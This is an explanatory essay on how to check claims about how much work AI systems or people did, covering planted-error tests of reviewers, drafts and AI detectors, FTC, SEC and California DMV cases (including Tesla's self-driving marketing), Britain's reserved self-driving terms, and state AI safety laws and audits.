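New York City's law on hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit and a notice to candidates when a tool will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this covers a tool whose score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by saying that its recruiters give the score no more weight than anything else. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and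 found audits from 18 and notices from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, since some may not use such tools and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies.

Suppose an insurer's software recommends accepting or refusing claims, and one employee reviews 300 recommendations an hour. That leaves 12 seconds for each, including opening the file. This is a strong reason for suspicion, but an average can mislead. If the reviewer spends 2 seconds on each of 290 simple claims, she has about 5 minutes for each of the other 10. The insurer should provide the time spent on each case.

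The override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer changes, is also ambiguous on its own. A rate of 1% could mean that the software is nearly always right or that the reviewer nearly always agrees with it. To tell these apart, a checker can plant errors. An expert prepares 50 realistic cases in which the recommendation is plainly wrong, and the checker mixes them with the ordinary ones over several days. The results for three invented reviewers might look like this:

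| Reviewer | Overrides of ordinary cases | Overrides of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Ben | 1% | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Carla | 10% | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Ana and Ben look identical in the insurer's normal statistics. But Ana catches most errors, so the fact that she finds few in ordinary cases suggests that the software makes few. Ben approves almost everything. From the sample of 50, we can be 95% confident that he would catch fewer than about 9% of such errors, so it would be more accurate to say that the software decides his cases.

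Carla looks like the most independent of the three based on the first column alone. She overrules the software ten times as often as Ana, but she overrules it no more often when it is wrong than in ordinary cases. She changes outcomes without improving them, perhaps because she has a quota of overrides to meet.

A competent person must be able to catch the planted mistakes with the information on the screen. If Ben never sees the medical report that would reveal the mistake, his score reflects how the insurer designed the job, not how diligent he is. This difference doesn't matter for judging the insurer's claim, since he isn't deciding the cases either way. The checker must also stop the planted decisions before they reach a real customer, and shouldn't tell the reviewers when the test will take place.

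### Looking for the machine's part

A claim that a person did the work needs to be restated more specifically, just like a claim that a machine did it. "I wrote this song" could mean the words, the melody, the arrangement or the performance. Once the claimant says which, the checker can ask for the material that such work normally leaves behind.

A document's edit history is often the quickest thing to check. People writing an essay tend to add sentences, delete them and return to earlier paragraphs over hours or days. If 900 polished words arrive in a single paste, they came from somewhere else, which could be the writer's own notebook or another file. A gradual history is weaker evidence that a person wrote the text, because anyone can retype a machine's output and software can imitate slow typing.

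Drafts are harder to fake when they contain mistakes that the author later fixed. A songwriter may have phone recordings with half a chorus and mumbled words, and a recording session usually leaves separate tracks and failed takes. An illustrator may have layered files and rough sketches. Allen gave the Copyright Office both the Midjourney image and the edited version, so anyone can compare them and see what he changed in Photoshop. Invoices are useful too, as they were for finding Presto's hidden workers. A subscription to a music generator that began the week before an album came out gives the checker something to ask about, though it doesn't prove that the machine wrote the album.

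The checker can also ask the claimant to do similar work without the tool. For the songwriter, that might mean writing two songs in two afternoons, with her usual instrument and no internet connection. Judges who don't know which songs are which could compare the new songs with the disputed ones and with anything she wrote before such tools existed. A large drop in quality would count against her claim, but not decisively, because some people write badly under observation and others need months. Doing well would show that she could have written the disputed songs, but not that she did.

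Planted errors can test authors as well as reviewers. A checker can give a mathematician a copy of her own proof with one step altered and see whether she finds the fault. Somebody who has never read the proof will probably miss it. The test separates people who understand their paper from people who only signed it, but a mathematician who spent a month studying a machine's proof would pass easily. Under Tian and Narayanan's rule, she still could not claim the machine's lemma as her own because she had checked it.

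A writer for the Copyright Society doubts that any of this can support a legal system. The writer argues that nobody can audit AI use in detail within a work, and that a label disclosing AI involvement is uninformative because that involvement can range from trivial to total. Both points are fair when a finished work has no records behind it, but they are less persuasive when records exist. An investigator could have answered most of the questions about Allen's picture from the Midjourney prompts and images. Although a dishonest claimant would hope for an entry of "unknown", that is the accurate entry for any claimant who kept no records.

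### What detectors can add

AI detectors are programs that estimate from a finished text or recording whether AI produced it, and their accuracy varies enormously. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four of them on 1,992 passages by people and AI versions of the same kinds of text. The best, the commercial product Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages, while an older open-source detector wrongly flagged roughly 30% or more of the human passages. A claim that a detector identified something as AI is therefore almost meaningless unless it includes the detector's name and version.

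People with the right experience can do well too. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used language models for writing to judge whether a person or a model had written each of 300 articles, and the majority verdict was wrong about only one. The models in both experiments are now more than a year old, so a checker needs new tests before assuming either result holds for current models.

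Detectors of AI-generated music can be accurate in tests but unreliable outside them. For *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar and colleagues at Deezer trained a detector that was right 99.8% of the time under test conditions. Simple changes to the audio, such as shifting the pitch, could make it fail, and someone who wants to hide a machine's work can make such changes in a minute. The detector was also less reliable on music from generators it hadn't been trained on.

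When few people are cheating, most accusations based on even a good detector can be false. If a detector catches 90% of AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, then in a competition with 1,000 entries, 50 of them by AI, it would flag about 45 AI songs and 9 or 10 human ones. Roughly one accusation in six would be wrong. If only 5 entries were by AI, it would flag 4 or 5 of those and about 10 human songs, so more than two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong.

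A detector also examines only the wording of a work, which may not show who supplied the ideas. People wrote the eigenweights paper, so a perfect text detector would classify it as human writing even though Aletheia supplied the mathematics. The same detector would flag a paper by a researcher who had every idea herself and asked an AI to improve her English. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask for the drafts, but they are still worth checking after a negative one.

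## What audiences and regulators should require

Drafts take time to request and to provide, and a check that uses logs, planted errors, second operators and literature searches could take weeks for a single song. Most claims don't warrant that much work, so the amount of evidence demanded should depend on what would happen if people believed the claim and it was wrong.

Suppose a collector is about to pay $300 for a print that the seller says was made entirely by a machine. If that is false, the print is worth only $200 to her. Even if she thinks there is a 30% chance of that, her expected loss is $30, and spending a day checking the artist's files would cost more than it could save. Now suppose a hospital is paying $2 million for software to read scans without a radiologist, and the software would be useless if the seller's claim were false. Even a 10% chance of that means an expected loss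 of $200,000, not counting harm to patients. The hospital should pay for a trial even though it trusts its seller more than the collector trusts hers.

| Judge | Minimum evidence | Who checks it | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery or concert audience | One or two sentences on what the program did, what people did, and how many outputs the artist chose from | The gallery, promoter or record label | The venue drops the autonomy claim and shows the work anyway |
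| Journal or prize committee | A restated claim for each stage of the work, the prompts and drafts, the number of attempts, and the name of whoever checked the result | Referees check the result; an editor or juror checks the records | The committee judges the work itself, records the division of labour as unknown, and gives no award that depends on it |
| Consumer or investor regulator | Tests or operating data that predate the claim and cover ordinary customers, with a count of all human help, including contractors' | Regulator's staff with power to demand internal files | The company withdraws the claim and may owe refunds or a penalty |
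| AI safety regulator | The definition and denominator behind every figure, logs of what people approved and refused, and a test of whether reviewers catch planted errors | Independent auditors with access to systems and staff | The regulator plans for the more dangerous possibility |

If evidence is missing in the first three rows, the claim remains unproven and the judge doesn't rely on it. A safety regulator can't always wait for evidence, so if a developer can't show that people oversee a powerful model, it is safer to plan as if nobody does.

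For journals, Tian and Narayanan suggest keeping a detailed, machine-readable record of the research alongside a paper that explains it to people. They think it would be hard to keep the two consistent. In one Aletheia paper, for example, the introduction credited the model with more than the interaction card did. A referee could pick three sentences about the AI's role from a paper and check each against the record, which might take an afternoon.

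### Evidence before the advertisement

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on advertising (FTC, 1984) requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. A company without one breaks the law even if the claim later proves true, although the FTC may then decide the case isn't worth bringing. The agency can therefore challenge a claim about a machine by examining what the seller knew at the time, without having to prove that the machine can't do what the seller promised.

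What counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. The rule also covers whatever a reasonable customer would infer from the claim. Someone who reads that software takes orders automatically will infer that nobody in a call centre is typing them, so a figure that leaves out off-site workers, as Presto's did, would be a poor basis for the claim.

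DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The final order, which the commissioners approved 5–0 in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

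DoNotPay could have run a simple test by giving 100 routine matters to both its chatbot and practising lawyers, then asking other lawyers to grade the results without knowing which were which. This would have measured the quality of the chatbot's work, which was the FTC's concern. A claim to replace a professional also implies that no professional helps behind the scenes, and only a log of human interventions could support that.

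A case against the company Air AI dealt more directly with autonomy. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the FTC accused Air AI of deceptively claiming that its tool could operate autonomously and let buyers replace employees or avoid hiring them. The FTC later announced a settlement that bans Air AI from marketing business opportunities. But the charges also covered promised earnings and refund guarantees, so the settlement doesn't show how a case about autonomy alone would end.

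The FTC protects businesses as well as consumers from exaggerated AI claims. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases over such claims since 2024, and seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so lawyers evidently disagree about which cases to include.

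Under the FTC's rule, a publisher should need a reasonable basis for advertising a work as "written entirely by people" or "written entirely by AI", since both are objective claims. The rule's main weakness is that buyers rarely see the evidence. The FTC normally asks for it in private, one company at a time, and most advertisers will never get a request.

### What companies tell investors

US securities law imposes no equivalent duty to assemble evidence beforehand. It forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The law also forbids half-truths, accurate statements that mislead because of what the speaker left out.

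Companies are harder to punish for silence than for misleading claims. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the main provision against misleading statements. A company that has never discussed how it fills orders may therefore be safe from such a suit if it doesn't mention its call centre, but it isn't safe if it advertises 95% automation and leaves the call centre out.

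The SEC brought its first cases of this kind in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in machine learning models to choose investments, but the SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. The two firms paid $400,000 between them. The SEC can bring some cases over careless misstatements, but prosecutors who bring fraud charges like those against Nate's founder have to prove that the person meant to deceive.

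The law protects forecasts more than claims about the present. A public company can usually avoid liability to private investors for a wrong prediction if it labelled the statement as a prediction and gave specific warnings. "Our AI will run the laboratory next year" is therefore much safer to say than "our AI runs the laboratory". Fleischaker advises companies to separate the two kinds of claim and to support those about the present with current evidence. Anyone checking a claim should also note its tense, because an audience can easily mistake a plan for a description of what the system already does.

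### Tesla's two descriptions of its cars

For a decade, Tesla has described its cars' autonomy in both the present and the future tense. Assessing those claims requires the scale of driving automation, from 0 to 5, published by the engineering association SAE International. A Level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car also drives itself only under certain conditions, but it can bring itself to safety without anyone taking over. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is the important one for a buyer, because responsibility for watching the road passes from the driver to the car there.

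Tesla's website claimed that its cars built since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving, and the company sold a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability". From May 2021, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla also advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

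Tesla had described the product differently in letters to the DMV itself in late 2020. One of its lawyers wrote that neither Autopilot, its basic driver-assistance package, nor Full Self-Driving Capability was an autonomous system, and placed the feature for city streets at Level 2. This classification had a practical advantage, because Level 2 cars are exempt from California's rules for testing autonomous cars on public roads, which require companies to get a permit and report how often their human drivers took over. The classification was also correct, since drivers did have to supervise the system, and it was the advertising that was inaccurate.

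The DMV brought a case against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. Its press release dates the accusations to November 2023, though newspapers reported an earlier version in 2022. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. The judge thought a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without the driver's constant attention, and called this belief "wrong" in a passage quoted by the Daily Dot.

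The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither suspension took effect.

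Tesla then sued to overturn the ruling. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV produced no evidence that any Californian was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that the features need supervision. The first point has some force, and a survey of buyers could have tested for confusion. The second is weaker, because when a warning contradicts a product's name, customers must work out which to believe.

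Three events in October 2026 left the dispute unfinished:

- Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, even with "Supervised" attached. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" but has kept the old name in the United States.
- A federal appeals court ruled that Californian buyers could not sue as a class over the hardware claim. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. They did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues.
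- On its earnings call, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027, as Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports.

Almost five years passed between the 2021 advertisements and the DMV's announcement that Tesla had complied, and the DMV's remedy was a change of wording. Germany got its change within weeks of talks with Tesla in September. In return, Germany could offer its support for approval across the EU, which Tesla wanted. A regulator that controls access to a market can correct a name faster than one that has to prove deception afterwards, but it may also be tempted to give up accuracy in exchange for something else.

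### Reserving the word "self-driving"

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally.

Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists eight terms that the government plans to reserve from 7 January 2027, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "drive itself". "Autonomous" and "automated" are on the list only as descriptions of the whole vehicle, so a company may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking". A business that uses a reserved term to promote an unauthorised vehicle to drivers commits a crime. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Managers are also liable if they agreed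 to the offence or if their neglect led to it.

"Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would probably be illegal in Britain for a car without authorisation, because adding "(Supervised)" is not among the defences. "Autopilot", "robotaxi" and "AI driver" aren't reserved terms. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026) says the last two will fall under a second, broader offence of confusing people about whether a vehicle can drive itself.

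Courts applying that second offence must assume that an unauthorised vehicle can't drive itself safely and legally. A manufacturer can't use even excellent test results as a defence and has to get authorisation first. This is stricter than the FTC's rule, under which the company assembles its own evidence and usually nobody looks at it. It also means courts don't have to decide how well a car drives each time they hear a complaint about marketing.

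The two offences protect people who use vehicles, so they don't cover exaggerations aimed only at investors. They also apply only to overstatement. If a company described an authorised self-driving car as mere "driver assistance", perhaps to blame its owner for a crash, it would commit neither offence. It might still break other consumer law, under which the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

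The British scheme depends on an official test of whether a vehicle can drive itself. No authority certifies that a machine can do research by itself, so someone would have to devise a test for that before a government could reserve phrases such as "discovered by AI" in the same way.

### What outsiders can verify about advanced AI

AI developers make two kinds of autonomy claims that matter for safety: how much of their research AI now does, and whether people still oversee the AI. Three state laws and a voluntary White House accord address the claims about oversight much better than the claims about research.

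California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The law prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could break the law by falsely claiming, in describing how it manages such risks, that its engineers approve every change an AI makes to the company's safety monitoring. A false claim that AI does 40% of the company's research probably wouldn't break the law unless the company also used the figure to argue that the risk was low. Outsiders may have a whistleblower's account as well as the company's documents, but SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit.

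New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. The frameworks will let outsiders see what oversight a company promises, but not whether the overseers do anything. Some research is again outside the main duties.

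Illinois goes further with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits don't start until 2028. An auditor who compares a company's safety framework with its practice could test a claim of human oversight, but would have no obvious reason to recalculate a research percentage from a press release.

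The White House accord of September 2026 will bring in auditors sooner. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The accord is voluntary, and as of early December 2026 it covers neither kind of autonomy claim in a way outsiders could rely on, though the standards could change this for human oversight.

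So none of the four appears to require anyone to provide evidence for a claim of automated research. If the company sells shares, securities law applies to the figure, but a court would ask whether the figure misled investors, not whether it should have triggered safeguards.

An auditor could check such a figure by reviewing a random sample of projects. Suppose a company reports that AI led 30% of its 2,000 research projects. The auditor draws 100 at random, and outside researchers apply the company's own definition to the records without seeing its ratings. If the company is right, they should find about 30 AI-led projects, and any result between 21 and 39 would be unsurprising. A result of 15 would be strong evidence that the company had overstated the share, and a result of 50 that it had understated it. A safety regulator should be more worried by understatement.

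### Objections to asking for records

Prompts and logs sometimes contain trade secrets, as companies object, but the figures that matter most usually don't. A rival who learns that people correct 70% of a company's orders still doesn't know how its software works. Where the details are sensitive, the company can show them to an inspector in confidence, as it would to the FTC. SB 53 similarly lets a developer black out trade secrets in what it publishes, but the developer must explain the gaps as far as it can and keep the full version for five years.

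A claimant can make later inspection of a log more trustworthy by publishing its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file, on the day of the announcement. The hash doesn't reveal the log, but changing even one letter of the log produces a completely different hash. If a dispute arises years later, an inspector can repeat the calculation to tell whether anyone has altered the file. This takes almost no time or money, but it can't show that the log was complete or accurate when the claimant published the hash. The public also has to trust the inspector, who in a small field may know the claimant well.

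For a painter or a three-person laboratory, the work is in organising and explaining records, since software can often save them automatically. Thresholds for closer review help limit this work. Prize organisers with 1,000 entries could ask every entrant for two sentences and a sealed folder of records, then read only 30 folders, from ten finalists and twenty other entrants chosen at random.

Thresholds are hard to set because the stakes can change after a developer makes a claim. The Belamy portrait sold for more than forty times its first estimate, and a rule based on that estimate would have required little of Obvious. It is therefore sensible for developers to keep the raw files even when nobody is entitled to see them yet. Revenue is easy to measure, but New York's threshold of $500 million could miss a small company that builds a dangerous system.

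People can also stage records. A team might run its system fifty times in private, help it whenever it fails, and then log the fifty-first run as if it were the first. Sealing that log wouldn't reveal the earlier runs. Random audits work better, provided that the auditor picks days from a year's ordinary work after it has happened, so the team can't know which days to rehearse for, and compares the logs with payroll, invoices and computing bills.

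Audits deter people only if the penalty is large enough. If an auditor examines 5% of claimants each year and detects 80% of the distortions among them, a dishonest claimant has a 4% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must be more than 25 times the gain. A company that could raise an extra $10 million by overstating its AI's autonomy would have to risk losing more than $250 million, but New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. Frequent audits of the few companies with the most at stake would narrow the gap, but the auditors would need real access. A company that hires its own auditor may prefer one who doesn't insist on it.

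The objection that disclosure punishes honest people is the hardest to answer because the experiments on AI labels support it. Suppose two poets use AI to write poems for a competition where disclosure is voluntary. One discloses it, and her poem gets 4.7 instead of the 5.0 it would have scored. The other doesn't and gets 4.8, so the less honest poet wins with the worse poem.

The organisers of a poetry prize could ask every entrant the same questions about AI use, have the jury score the poems without seeing the answers, and check the answers only before awarding the prize. If the rules allow AI, the poet with the highest score wins, even if they used it. The questions should ask what the poet did and what the AI did, because a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish correcting a comma from generating the whole poem. But readers will learn about the AI once the poem is published, and no procedure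 can stop them from liking the poem less because of it.

The organisers should also treat overstating and understating AI's role alike. A competition that disqualifies people for hiding AI but ignores those who exaggerate its role for publicity will encourage entrants to exaggerate. The penalties can't always be equal, however, because the harm depends on who relies on the claim. Overstating what a car can do may kill its driver, while a safety regulator has more to fear from a developer that understates what its model can do alone. But everyone can have the same duty to hold the evidence before making a claim, whether it favours the machine or the people.
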